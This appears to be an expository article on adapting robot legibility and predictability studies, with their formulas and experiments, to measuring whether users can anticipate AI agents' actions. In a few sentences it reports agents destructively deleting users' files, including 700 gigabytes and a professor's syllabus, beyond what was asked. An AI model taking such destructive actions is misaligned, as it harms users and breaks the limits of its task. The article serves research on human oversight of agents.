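# Measuring How Well People Can Predict AI Agents, with Methods from Robot Legibility Studies

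## What legibility and predictability mean

Legibility and predictability both concern how well people can understand a machine by watching its behaviour. Robotics researchers developed the concepts for robots that share a workspace with people. They test them by showing someone part of a movement, then asking what the robot is aiming for or what it will do next. Users of AI agents, the software systems that edit files and send messages on a person's behalf, have a similar problem, but they can usually observe much less of what the system is doing.

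Two bottles stand close together, and a robot arm is about to pick up the one on the right. People who know the target mostly expect the arm to take the shortest path, a straight line. Someone who does not know the target learns little from the first half of that movement, because a reach for the left bottle would begin almost the same way. If the arm instead swings out to the right before closing in, an onlooker can identify the target early. But that movement looks a bit odd, and someone who already knew the target would probably not have expected it.

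Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, used a scene of this kind to define legibility and predictability. Motion is legible if an observer watching it can infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. The observer is whoever judges or predicts the behaviour, usually a person, though a model can stand in for one.

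The word "legible" comes from handwriting, which can be predictable but hard to read. People form their letters carefully when they write for others, but fall back on habit in a diary. A friend who opened the diary would expect the usual scrawl and still struggle to read it.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that legibility and predictability are different properties and often conflict. Roboticists had often treated legibility as a result of predictable motion. When a robot reaches for the only bottle on a table, a straight reach is both expected and unambiguous. If a second bottle is close by, the straight reach is still expected, but it no longer makes clear which bottle the robot is reaching for. Predictability also depends on who is watching. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people with no technical background how a particular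 two-armed robot would reach for a bottle, they got five different answers.

### The root in psychology

Both directions of inference come from research on how people interpret each other. In *Obsessed with goals*, Csibra and Gergely (2007) argued that people can hardly help treating what others do as a means to some end. In their example, you watch someone busy at a kitchen counter and conclude that they are making coffee, which is an inference from action to goal. You then expect them to heat water and put coffee into a cup, which is an inference from goal to action. People switch between the two all the time. If the person's hand moves towards the tea bags, you can revise your guess about the goal, or step in and say that you don't like tea.

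Neither inference follows from the evidence alone. There are countless ways to make coffee, including growing the beans first, so an observer needs a further assumption to narrow the possibilities. Dragan and Srinivasa use the principle of rational action, an idea from psychology that people expect others to act efficiently. This principle explains both reaches in the bottle example. A straight reach is an efficient start towards either bottle, so it gives the observer little indication of which one is the goal. A reach that swings right would be an inefficient way to get to the left bottle but only slightly inefficient for the right one, so the observer infers that the right bottle is the goal.

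This expectation appears very early in life. *Goal representation in the infant brain* describes two standard experiments that rely on infants looking longer at events that surprise them. In one, infants watch a hand reach repeatedly for one of two objects, and the experimenters then swap the objects' places. From as early as three months, infants look longer when the hand reaches for the other object, which suggests that they had linked the reach to a particular object. In the other, infants watch someone reach over an obstacle. After the experimenters remove the obstacle, infants from at least six months look longer if the person still takes the detour. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* reports the same reaction to an unnecessary detour in 24 twelve-month-olds, with a Bayes factor of about 324, meaning the data were that many times more likely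 if the effect was real than if it was absent.

Some of this carries over to machines. The review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* reports that infants from six and a half months could identify the goals of a humanoid robot. Twelve-month-olds respond when a robot turns its gaze, but they do not expect an object to appear where it looks, as they would with a human. An agent working on a file server has no head or arms for an observer to watch, as those robots did.

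### AI agents and the unseen middle of a task

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear space on their small team's shared drive. The agent lists the folders, sorts them by size, opens a few files, looks for duplicates, archives some of the material it has selected and deletes the rest. It then sends a short message saying how much space it freed. Between the request and that message, the agent may take dozens of actions that the user sees only by opening the trace, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and their results.

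Both robot questions have a counterpart here. A colleague who doesn't know about the request might see the first twenty actions in the trace and wonder whether the agent is tidying up, moving the whole drive somewhere else, or looking for one document. If the colleague can tell early on, the behaviour is legible. The person who made the request knows the goal and wants to predict what the agent will do, such as whether it will delete last year's video exports or archive them, and whether it will touch other people's folders. Predictability is probably more useful to users, since they generally know what they asked for. Legibility still matters because a request like "clear some space" leaves a good deal open, and a user who checks partway through has to work out which approach the agent has taken.

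Some evidence suggests that users lack roughly this kind of knowledge. For *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer, and about similar systems. Some assumed that the system would ask before each meaningful action. Others realised only during the interview that it might carry out many steps after a single instruction; one had expected it to "kind of stop and ask me a lot". Participants also doubted whether they could tell afterwards what the agent had changed. The sample is small, and the interviewers did not test anyone's predictions of a real agent's next action. The study therefore shows that people feel unsure, but not how often their predictions would be wrong.

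News reports describe losses that followed when an AI agent did something its user didn't expect. *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn* (Habbe, 2026) describes a developer who wanted to clear out digital junk that was taking up disk space, and whose AI assistant deleted 700 gigabytes. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that a law professor asked an agent to renumber pages and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Both requests were mundane and gave no hint of what followed. These anecdotes don't show how common such losses are.

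### Why anyone would test this

The most obvious use of measuring predictability is in deciding what to delegate. Before leaving an agent alone with the shared drive, a team would want to know roughly what it will do there, and general impressions are a poor guide. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes a study in which 31 people tried representative tasks on two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents' capabilities did not match users' understanding of them. If people who know the request still cannot predict which kinds of file an agent will delete, the team has a reason to confine it to one folder or make it ask first.

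People who monitor an agent need to know what they expect it to do, so that they can notice when it does something else and decide when to interrupt it. The observer in the kitchen notices the hand going to the tea bags because they expected coffee. Similarly, a user who expects old files to go into an archive will notice a delete command, while a user with no particular expectation may well let it run.

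Developers sometimes replace the language model inside an agent, and what users have learned about its behaviour may then no longer hold. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, which appears to concern the same loss that Habbe described, reports that an automatic switch to a different model may have contributed. One incident cannot establish that the switch changed the agent's behaviour. Running the same prediction test before and after an update could give better evidence. If people who know the old version predict the new one clearly less accurately, their expectations no longer fit. The tester would first have to check how much the agent varies from run to run without an update.

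A good record afterwards may serve users better than a forecast. Peng and Li's participants preferred seeing what the agent had touched and changed to receiving only warnings in advance. That seems right to me for anything a user can undo, where a clear log and a restore button may help more than any forecast. They help less when a message has already gone out or files have no backup.

A good predictability result would not mean that an agent is safe. An agent that empties every folder it can reach is easy to predict. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) make the same point about robots in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*. They note that a robot can behave predictably and still make harmful contact, and they treat safety as a separate requirement.

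### Actions, success and self-knowledge

"Predictability" has a second meaning in work on AI agents, and the difference matters when reading the results. The robot tests measure how well people predict actions. On the shared drive, that means predicting that the agent will list the largest folders and then delete the old video exports.

Predicting whether the agent will succeed is different from predicting what it will do. Someone who has used it fifty times may know that it nearly always frees enough space but not know which folders it will empty. It is also possible to know exactly which folders it will empty without knowing whether the team still needs the files in them.

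An agent may also forecast its own success. If it succeeds on about 80 per cent of the tasks for which it reports 80 per cent confidence beforehand, that figure is a useful guide to whether it will succeed, even for a user who could not foresee any of its actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "predictability" to mean this ability of a system to recognise when it is likely to fail. A high predictability score in this sense is therefore no evidence that people can anticipate the agent's actions.

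### The state of published work

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an evaluation that applies robot-style legibility or predictability tests to AI agents. Such a study would show people the first part of an agent's trace, ask them to identify its goal or predict its next actions, and score their answers. One may exist under a different name, since few people outside robotics use these terms. The robot experiments are published, but extending them to AI agents, including what to show, what to ask and how to score the answers, still appears to be a proposal.

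Robotics researchers still use both ideas. Pagliarani and colleagues group predictability and legibility in physical robots under the term "behavioral intelligibility". *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) extends legibility from single movements to whole plans. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) extends it to groups, and found that teams of artificial agents worked more efficiently on collaborative tasks when their members could act legibly.

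Language models in this research often act as the observer. In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a model stands in for a human observer and judges whether a robot's behaviour would seem legible or predictable, among other labels. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026) has models predict a human collaborator's next move, whereas a user of an AI agent needs to predict the agent's.

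The most closely related research is probably on simulatability, meaning how accurately someone can predict a model's output on a new input. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested how well people and language models could predict a model's answers, with and without the model's own explanations. Much of its design could carry over to studies of agents. But each answer is a single output rather than a sequence of actions, so the test can't be paused partway through to ask participants what comes next.

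*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to think that language models' responses follow regular patterns. Its statistical model inferred a belief from some of a language model's responses and used it to predict the others. It accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in those other responses for highly capable language models, but did much worse for weaker ones. The statistical model was fitted to many examples, and a person reading a trace may pick up far less.

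## How robot studies measure what observers infer

Dragan and colleagues expressed the bottle example mathematically in 2013, and Dragan and Srinivasa worked it out at greater length in a journal article a year later. Their formulas predict what people will infer from a movement. The researchers also showed people videos to find out what they inferred, and these inferences did not always match the predictions.

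### From cost to goal

The model starts from a cost function, C, which assigns a number to every path the robot could take, with lower numbers for paths the observer would consider more efficient. For most of their examples, Dragan and Srinivasa set C to half the squared speed of the movement, added up from start to finish. If the movement has a fixed duration and nothing stands in the way, the lowest-cost path is a straight line at constant speed. C describes what the observer expects, which may be very different from what is efficient for the robot's motors. For example, an observer who expects the arm to keep well away from a vase would assign a high cost to a path that passes close to it.

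Once the observer knows the goal, the path they should expect is the cheapest one that gets there. The score for any path is

predictability = exp(−C)

where exp(−C) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −C. The score is 1 at a cost of zero and shrinks towards 0 as the cost rises. A slightly bent path is therefore a little less expected than a straight one, and a wildly looping path is much less expected.

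To infer an unknown goal, the observer works backwards. The arm has moved from its start to some point along the way, and there are several objects it could be reaching for. For each object, take the cost of the movement so far and add the cost of the cheapest way to finish from here. Then subtract the cost of the cheapest path from the start. The result is the detour, meaning the cost the robot has wasted if this object was its goal all along. The probability of each goal is then

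P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour)

P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, except that Dragan and Srinivasa approximate the sum over every way the robot could complete the movement by using only the most efficient one.

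As an invented example, suppose the cost of a path is its length, and the two bottles stand 10 units from the hand and 3 units from each other. The arm reaches straight for the right bottle. After 5 units it has 5 left to go, and the left bottle is about 5.4 away. A trip to the left bottle by this route would total 10.4 units, which is 0.4 longer than the direct path. The weights are exp(0) = 1 for the right bottle and exp(−0.4) = 0.67 for the left, so halfway through the reach the right bottle has a probability of 60 per cent, only slightly better than chance.

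If the arm swings out instead, at a similar stage it has travelled 5.7 units and is 5 units from the right bottle and 6.3 from the left. The detours are 0.7 units for the right bottle and 2.0 for the left, which give weights of 0.50 and 0.135 and a 79 per cent probability for the right bottle. But the path is 0.7 units longer than the straight one, which halves its predictability score.

The legibility score follows this probability over the whole movement:

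legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

This is a weighted average of the probability the observer assigns to the true goal. T is the total duration, and the weight f(t) is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end, when any path makes the goal obvious. Suppose the probability is measured at four evenly spaced moments with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. A path that gives the true goal probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 scores 0.64. A path that gives it 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 scores 0.76, because it makes the true goal more probable early on.

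Dragan and Srinivasa then wrote a program that starts from the straight path and changes it step by step to raise this score. The program began to exaggerate the movement away from the other object, as animators do, although nobody had programmed it to. The closer together the objects are, the larger the exaggeration has to be. With three objects in a row and the middle one as the target, the straight reach is already the most legible, because leaning to either side would suggest a neighbour.

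### Asking people to stop the video

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 432 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each video showed a character reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The character was a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human whose head was cropped out so that viewers couldn't use gaze to guess the target. Each character had two videos, one of a path that scored higher on predictability and one of a path that scored higher on legibility. For HERB, the more predictable path scored 0.54 on predictability and 0.63 on legibility, and the more legible path scored 0.42 on predictability and 0.67 on legibility.

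One set of participants judged predictability. They knew the goal and saw the character in its starting position, then drew the path they imagined it would take. Next they watched the video, rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched what they had imagined, and drew what they had just seen. Each person saw both videos of only one character, because watching the dot move might have changed what they expected of the robot.

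Another group of participants judged legibility. Each watched one video without knowing the goal, and had to stop it as soon as they knew which object the character was reaching for, then name the object. Wrong answers scored zero, and right answers scored more the earlier they came. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones. Someone who guessed at a random moment would average 2.5.

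People inferred the robot's goal sooner from the legible paths, but the effect was small. The choice of path accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. Predictability ratings were an average of 0.8 points higher for the predictable paths, and the choice of path also accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in those ratings.

The researchers acknowledge that the scoring rule treats a wrong early guess as final. A viewer who stops the video early and guesses wrong gets zero, even though a few more seconds would have corrected them. The researchers therefore also estimated the chance of a correct answer at each moment, assuming that everyone starts at 50 per cent and is certain by the end. The estimated chance was higher for the legible path throughout.

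A stop button also combines how clear the movement is and how cautious the viewer is in a single number. People who watched the human character were mostly right when they answered, but they answered later than people in the other groups, and the legible path had less of an advantage. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that viewers have firm expectations of how humans move, and lose confidence as soon as a human does something slightly odd. That is plausible, but viewers who wanted to be surer before answering would also have answered late.

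### Why HERB's straight reach was not predictable

The predictability result did not hold for every character. People clearly rated the straight path as closer to what they had imagined for the dot, but for HERB the legible path matched their expectations at least as well. The drawings were consistent with these ratings: people mostly drew straight lines for the dot and the human, while the drawings for HERB were split between straight lines and paths that curved out like the legible one.

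The five people who gave five different answers in the follow-up were describing HERB, and each had a reason:

- One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, so it would have to come in from the right.
- Another also expected a reach from the right, but because a robot would be more careful than a human.
- A third doubted that HERB was flexible enough for a natural reach and expected it to move one joint at a time, in two straight segments.
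- The fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above.
- The last thought it would push against the other object as a prop.

These people were reasoning about efficiency, as the theory predicts, but with their own ideas of what HERB's body could do. The cost function was based on a robot that could easily move in a straight line, and they imagined a robot with different abilities. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that to be predictable, a robot would have to adapt to the person watching it. Showing people more of the robot's motion can also help, up to a point.

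The result for the human character is less certain than the article suggests. Dragan and Srinivasa count it as support for their hypothesis, but they report a p-value of 0.28. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The figure may be a typo for 0.028, but the journal version, published a year after the conference paper, still has 0.28. Until someone rechecks the data, only the result for the dot clearly supports the hypothesis in the predictability half of the experiment.

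### When exaggeration goes too far

According to the formula, the further a path swings out, the clearer its goal becomes. With two goals and the squared-speed cost, the program can keep raising the legibility score indefinitely while the path gets stranger. Dragan and Srinivasa doubted that people could still infer the goal from such extreme paths, so they set an upper limit on the cost of the path and tested different limits.

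They made seven videos of the dot, one of the straight path and six with limits of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Each participant watched one video, slowed down to 28 seconds, and stopped it when they knew the goal. In the 297 usable answers, the effect was much larger than in the first experiment, and the choice of path accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was clearly more legible than the straight one. The average score peaked at a limit of 40 but did not fall significantly after that, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

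The individual answers showed why. With the most extreme path, people tended to either stop the video almost at once or wait until the end. Few people stopped in the middle, so the scores could not show whether that part was confusing.

In a follow-up with 90 people, the researchers stopped the movement halfway themselves, then asked people to name the goal and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Both accuracy and confidence were higher for the path with a limit of 40 than for the straight path or the most extreme one. People who saw the extreme path were also much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object (p < 0.001). The formula cannot produce that answer, because it divides all the probability among its listed goals.

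*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) reported that confidence drops significantly once a path goes beyond the limit. The journal article again prints a puzzling p-value for this drop, 0.45, although the test statistic beside it (t = 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom) would normally give about 0.02. This is probably another misprint. The overall test across the three paths gave a p-value of 0.03, and the finding about "neither object" is strong enough without this comparison.

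### Choosing the stopping points in advance

Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, based their method on fixed stopping points. They filmed a robot arm making eight different movements towards one of three coloured objects, and made clips ending 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the way through each film. About 80 people watched each movement, 640 in all. After every clip, they chose one of the three objects or "no answer". A clip's legibility is the share of people who named the right object.

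Asking for a guess after each clip gives results that are easier to interpret than a stop-button score, and it shows where in a movement people go wrong. People at first misread two of the eight movements, one of which the researchers had designed to mislead. For a third, accuracy unexpectedly dipped at the halfway point before recovering, which a single number for the whole movement would not have shown. One drawback of the design is that each person saw all four clips of a movement in order and may have stuck with an earlier guess.

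Wallkotter and colleagues used the human answers to check ten published legibility formulas without running a new experiment for each. Most of the correlations were only moderate, at around 0.5. Some were negative because the formulas penalise long paths, while people guess better the more of a path they have seen. The one formula that did much better uses people's guesses as an input, so it still requires collecting them.

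In a second test, 102 people watched two simulated movements, each cut off halfway, from one of three camera angles. The angle changed how well people guessed, but Dragan and Srinivasa's score ignores it. The score also ranked the two movements in the wrong order, rating the straight one as more legible. This is only one wrong comparison, so it is weak evidence about the formula in general. But together with the moderate correlations in the larger test, it is a good reason not to use a formula in place of human observers.

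### Making tea with a robot

Studies can also have people work alongside a robot instead of watching a video of one. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people each did a task with a robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the participant collected the tea ingredients that went with that colour. Participants who could tell early which cup the robot was reaching for could start collecting ingredients sooner.

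The robot moved in one of three ways:

- **Functional** motion reached the cup without hitting anything. A standard planner found a route by trying out random arm positions, so the arm could twist about on the way.
- **Predictable** motion took the cheapest path.
- **Legible** motion exaggerated the reach to make the right cup clear.

Each participant worked with all three, in varying order, and was told only that they were different "programs". A round consisted of four orders. The third was the main test, because two cups stood close together and the participant did not know which one was next. The researchers measured coordination time, the time from when the robot started moving until the participant said the right colour aloud or reached for the right ingredients.

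Legible motion cut coordination time by 33 per cent compared with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it. Participants were far slower with functional motion than with either of these, but this result somewhat overstates the advantage of the other two, because the researchers generated several functional paths and picked the one with the lowest legibility score. On the first order, where the cups stood well apart, legible and predictable motion did equally well.

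Fifteen participants finished the whole task sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference in total time was not significant (p = 0.27). The video recordings suggest one reason is that some people worked out the right cup early but then looked back at the robot to make sure, which used up part of the time they had saved.

One participant noticed that the cups came in the same order every round. By his third round, the functional one, he knew the next cup almost immediately. His coordination time alone would suggest that he had read a nearly unreadable movement very well, but he hadn't needed the movement to predict the cup. In any test of this kind, researchers can mistake knowledge of the task for understanding of the behaviour.

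### The gap between ratings and predictions

After the rounds, participants also rated statements about the three programs. Some were about predictability, such as whether the reach matched what they would have expected for that cup. Others were about legibility, such as whether it was easy to tell which cup the robot was going for. If people can tell predictability from legibility, they should rate the predictable motion highest on the first kind of statement and the legible motion highest on the second.

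Contrary to expectation, people tended to rate the legible motion higher on both, although neither difference was significant. Some described the legible reach as "direct" or even "efficient". Some misremembered the predictable reach as heading for the wrong cup at first. Dragan and colleagues call this rationalisation. The legible motion had made the job easier, and people concluded afterwards that they would have expected it.

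They also report a correlation of 0.91 between the two kinds of rating. This covers all three motion types, and functional motion scored badly on everything. One motion with low ratings of both kinds can produce a high correlation even if people distinguish perfectly well between the other two motions. It is stronger evidence that the predictable motion did not get the highest predictability rating.

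To check their explanation, the researchers ran a follow-up without the job. Sixteen people online first saw an example of the robot's motion and thought about how it would move in the test scene. They then watched the predictable and the legible reach and chose the one that better matched their expectation. They chose the predictable reach about 70 per cent of the time (p = 0.025). Each person probably chose twice, because the p-value fits 22 choices out of 32, whereas 11 out of 16 would not be enough to rule out chance. The follow-up also used videos instead of a live robot and a choice between two motions instead of a rating scale, and either change could have affected the answers. Rationalisation is still the most natural explanation, but the evidence for it comes from two small samples.

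The most important choice in designing a test is whether people answer before or after they see the movement. Someone who says afterwards that a movement was what they expected may only mean that it caused them no trouble, whereas a path they drew beforehand is an answer that someone else can check. The participants in the 432-person experiment gave both drawings and ratings, and the drawings explained the HERB result in a way that the ratings could not. The same presumably applies to an AI agent on a shared drive. A user who has just got 50 gigabytes back may well say that the agent did what they expected, even if they could not have named beforehand one of the folders it emptied.

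Ratings are still useful for measuring what people like. Twelve of the 18 participants in the tea-making study preferred the legible motion overall, which a measure of speed could not have shown. But ratings can also be high for the wrong reasons. One participant liked the functional motion best, and a couple rated it the most intelligent of the three, possibly because its random twists made the robot seem to have a mind of its own.

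### Passing a robot in a hallway

In the experiments so far, people paid full attention to the robot and kept out of its way. For *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) built a hallway, 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, where people walked towards a wheeled robot as it came the other way. Participants went back and forth to put stickers on a board at each end, and met the robot on every trip.

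In the first study, 45 people encountered a robot steered in five ways. One way made the robot's destination clear, which is the usual idea of legibility. Three made clear which side it would pass on. The fifth only avoided collisions. After each trial, participants rated the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go". The ratings did not differ significantly between the five ways of steering.

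People's movements did differ. At each instant, the researchers calculated how close the robot and the person would come if both kept their current speed and direction. The conflict-resolution time is the time between when this predicted gap rose above 0.8 metres for good and when the two came closest. A longer time means the two settled earlier who would pass where.

| What the robot conveyed | Conflict-resolution time (seconds) | Robot's share of the avoidance |
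|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing the side that was already emerging | 1.63 | 23% |
| Passing side, fixed at random beforehand | 1.22 | 18% |
| Passing side, chosen to suit the person's path | 1.16 | 19% |
| Nothing beyond avoiding collisions | 0.28 | 14% |
| Destination | 0.08 | 9% |

People also changed speed less abruptly with the three passing-side strategies than with the other two, even though their legibility ratings did not differ. The tea study found a different mismatch, in which people gave high predictability ratings to a motion that the theory counts as less predictable.

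A simpler explanation for the flat ratings, though, is that the statement was about where the robot wanted to go, which was hardly in doubt in a hallway with two ends. People needed to know on which side the robot would pass, and the statement didn't cover that. The conflict-resolution time isn't a clean measure of understanding either, because the predicted gap widens if the robot moves aside early, whether or not the person has understood anything. The last column shows that the robot did more of the avoiding under the passing-side strategies. Goyal and colleagues also added this measure after the ratings had shown no difference, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

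The second study added a distraction. Another 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. The study tested three of the five strategies: the first and third in the table, and plain collision avoidance. The distracted group reported about twice as much mental demand as the undistracted group and walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11.

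Distracted participants' ratings did not differ significantly between strategies, even for competence, on which undistracted people had favoured the two passing-side strategies. Conflict-resolution times still differed significantly, at 2.35 and 1.78 seconds for the passing-side strategies and 0.81 seconds for collision avoidance. Goyal and colleagues had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but they found no evidence of this, and the benefit was about the same in both groups. However, 91 per cent of the distracted participants answered every question about the passage correctly, so they may have had plenty of attention left for the robot.

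## Deciding what the observer must predict

Participants in the tea-making study needed to know which cup the robot was reaching for. Someone who has asked an agent to clear space on a shared drive already knows what it is aiming for, and has other things to worry about. A tester who stops the agent's trace partway through can ask an observer at least five different questions:

| Question | What the observer has to go on | When it fits |
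|---|---|---|
| What is the agent's goal? | The actions so far | The observer did not set the task, or the agent may have set itself a goal |
| What will it do next? | The goal and the actions so far | Someone approves actions one at a time |
| How will it finish? | The goal and the actions so far | Someone has delegated the task and will not watch every step |
| Was this what you expected? | The goal and part or all of the trace | Someone is reviewing the work |
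| Will it touch a named thing, such as a file, an account or money? | The goal and the actions so far | One particular mistake would be costly |

An observer who can predict one thing about an agent may not be able to predict another. For example, a user may be sure that the agent's next command will list a folder, but have no idea whether the agent will later delete what it finds there.

### What the user already knows

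Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. When practitioners use an agent, they state a goal in ordinary language and the agent chooses the actions. They understood the agents mainly through what they could review, such as outputs and logs, and were less sure what happened out of view.

Such a user already knows the overall goal but not how the agent will pursue it, so asking them to name the goal would test very little. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018) illustrate the difference with a household robot helping to cook dinner. When it picks up a knife, you may wonder what the knife is for. Once you know it will slice vegetables, you still need to know in which order it will slice them, so that you can work around it.

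Researchers can instead ask observers to predict the agent's next action. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 people did this, first without an explanation and then with one. This question suits a user who has to approve each command, but it has two weaknesses.

Many of an agent's next steps are routine. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), a small language model was given statistics on which action usually follows which, and it predicted the next action correctly 70.5 per cent of the time in traces from SWE-agent, a coding agent. A person who has learned the same patterns could score well without understanding where a particular task is heading.

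A command also may not reveal its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs an ordinary command to build a program. Unknown to the user, the project contains malicious code that reads a private key during the build. The user could predict the command perfectly and still not predict that running it would expose the key.

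Salerno and colleagues also recommend that permission systems let users reject a single action without rejecting the whole approach, and vice versa. A user has to foresee where an approach leads to reject it in time, so "how will the agent finish?" is probably the better question for most delegated tasks.

### Predicting the rest of the plan

Fisac and colleagues call this property t-predictability. It is the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions correctly infers all the remaining ones:

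t-predictability = P(aₜ₊₁, …, a_T | S, G, a₁, …, aₜ)

Here S is the starting situation, G is the goal, a₁ is the first action and a_T is the last. If t is zero, the observer has seen no actions and must predict the whole plan, which is ordinary predictability.

To calculate it, Fisac and colleagues assume that the observer expects the robot to prefer cheap plans but not always to find the cheapest. Each possible way of finishing gets a weight that shrinks as its cost rises, much as in the motion formulas:

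P(completion | goal, actions so far) = exp(−β × cost of completion) ÷ sum of exp(−β × cost) over all completions

The positive number β sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to be efficient. If β is very large, the observer confidently expects the lowest-cost completion, and if it is close to zero, every completion seems about equally likely. The cost of the actions already taken cancels out because all the completions share it, so a plan can start inefficiently and still be easy to predict from then on.

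In one example, a robot has to visit five numbered targets. The shortest route goes to target 5 first. Target 4 is then the obvious next stop, but the order of the other three remains unclear. If the robot starts with target 1 instead, it travels further, but people can guess that it will continue to 2, 3, 4 and 5 in order. A planner designed for legibility starts with a fixed goal and looks for a way to convey it. Here the planner chooses the beginning and end of the route together, so that people can predict the end from the beginning.

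For an online experiment, the researchers recruited 242 people and excluded 42 who failed attention checks. Participants first practised finding the quickest route through a set of targets. They then watched a robot visit zero, one or two targets out of five or six, and clicked on the rest in the order they expected the robot to visit them. Each person always saw the same number of visits but worked with three robots. One took the shortest route, another took the route that should be easiest to predict after one visit, and the third took the route that should be easiest to predict after two.

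People who had seen no visits predicted the shortest-route robot best, and people who had seen one visit predicted the robot designed for one visit best. People who had seen two visits predicted the robot designed for two better than the shortest-route robot, but not significantly better than the robot designed for one (p = 0.56).

The formula's probability of a correct answer correlated at 0.87 with the share of people who answered correctly. This is a strong correlation, but some of it probably reflects how much was left to predict. Five targets can come in 120 different orders, but only six orders remain after two visits, so almost any sensible model would predict more correct answers at that point. The practice round had also taught people to think in terms of short routes, which the formula also favors. The researchers chose layouts with a large theoretical gain in predictability, so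 the robots' advantage may be smaller in other layouts.

Participants did not always like the robot they could predict best. The robot designed to be predicted after two visits opened with moves that seemed irrational, and it especially annoyed people who had to predict it after fewer than two. One wrote, "I want to beat this robot against a wall."

In the second study, 14 people worked with a real robot that had to switch off five power sources in turn. Participants used a phone to steer a small ball-shaped robot and had to jam the sensors at the third, fourth and fifth sources before the other robot got there. The order in which they jammed the sensors showed their prediction, so the researchers didn't have to interrupt them to ask.

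Participants completed more rounds successfully when the robot planned its route to be predictable after one visit than when it took the shortest route (p < 0.001). They also jammed the sensors in the right order more often, and 12 of the 14 preferred the robot that planned to be predictable. Some of the layouts were ones on which the online participants had predicted the shortest-route robot better, which makes the comparison somewhat fairer. However, the sample was small, and both studies used the same kind of task.

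### The shared drive, worked through

Suppose the agent has just listed the files on the shared drive by size, and the user can imagine it finishing by deleting the old video exports, moving them to an archive, or compressing them where they are. The costs below are invented values for how much work the user thinks each option would still take, and β is 1.

| How the agent finishes | Cost after "list files by size" | Probability | Cost after "create an archive folder" | Probability |
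|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the old exports | 2 | 0.42 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Moves them to an archive | 2 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Compresses them in place | 3 | 0.16 | 5 | 0.02 |

After the listing, the weights are exp(−2) = 0.135 for deleting, the same for archiving, and exp(−3) = 0.050 for compressing. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.320, gives the probabilities. The listing is an equally good start for deleting and archiving, so a user who guesses wrong has not misread anything.

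Then the agent creates an archive folder. Archiving now requires only 1 more unit of work, because part of it is done. The other two require more than before, because the agent would have to remove a folder it had just made for no reason. The weights are now 0.018, 0.368 and 0.007, so archiving gets a probability of 0.368 ÷ 0.393, or about 94 per cent. With a β of 0.5, which represents a user who expects less efficiency, it would get about 74 per cent.

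T-predictability rises only when the user becomes more confident in what the agent actually does. If the agent archives the exports, its t-predictability has risen from 0.42 to 0.94. If it deletes them, its t-predictability has fallen from 0.42 to 0.05, even though the user has become more confident.

This example treats "move them to an archive" as a single outcome, although it might take the agent forty commands. Fisac and colleagues expect the remaining plan to be short in realistic applications, because people can't reason well about long sequences. A test for AI agents would therefore have to group commands into steps that mean something to the user. Their experiments don't show how well this adaptation of their method would work.

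### Expected, but not foreseen

A user might find both deleting and archiving reasonable and still be unable to predict which one the agent would choose. Planning researchers call this kind of reasonableness explicability. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) defines it as how close a plan is to what the observer expects, given a known goal. The observer may have several acceptable plans in mind, and a plan is explicable if it is close to any one of them.

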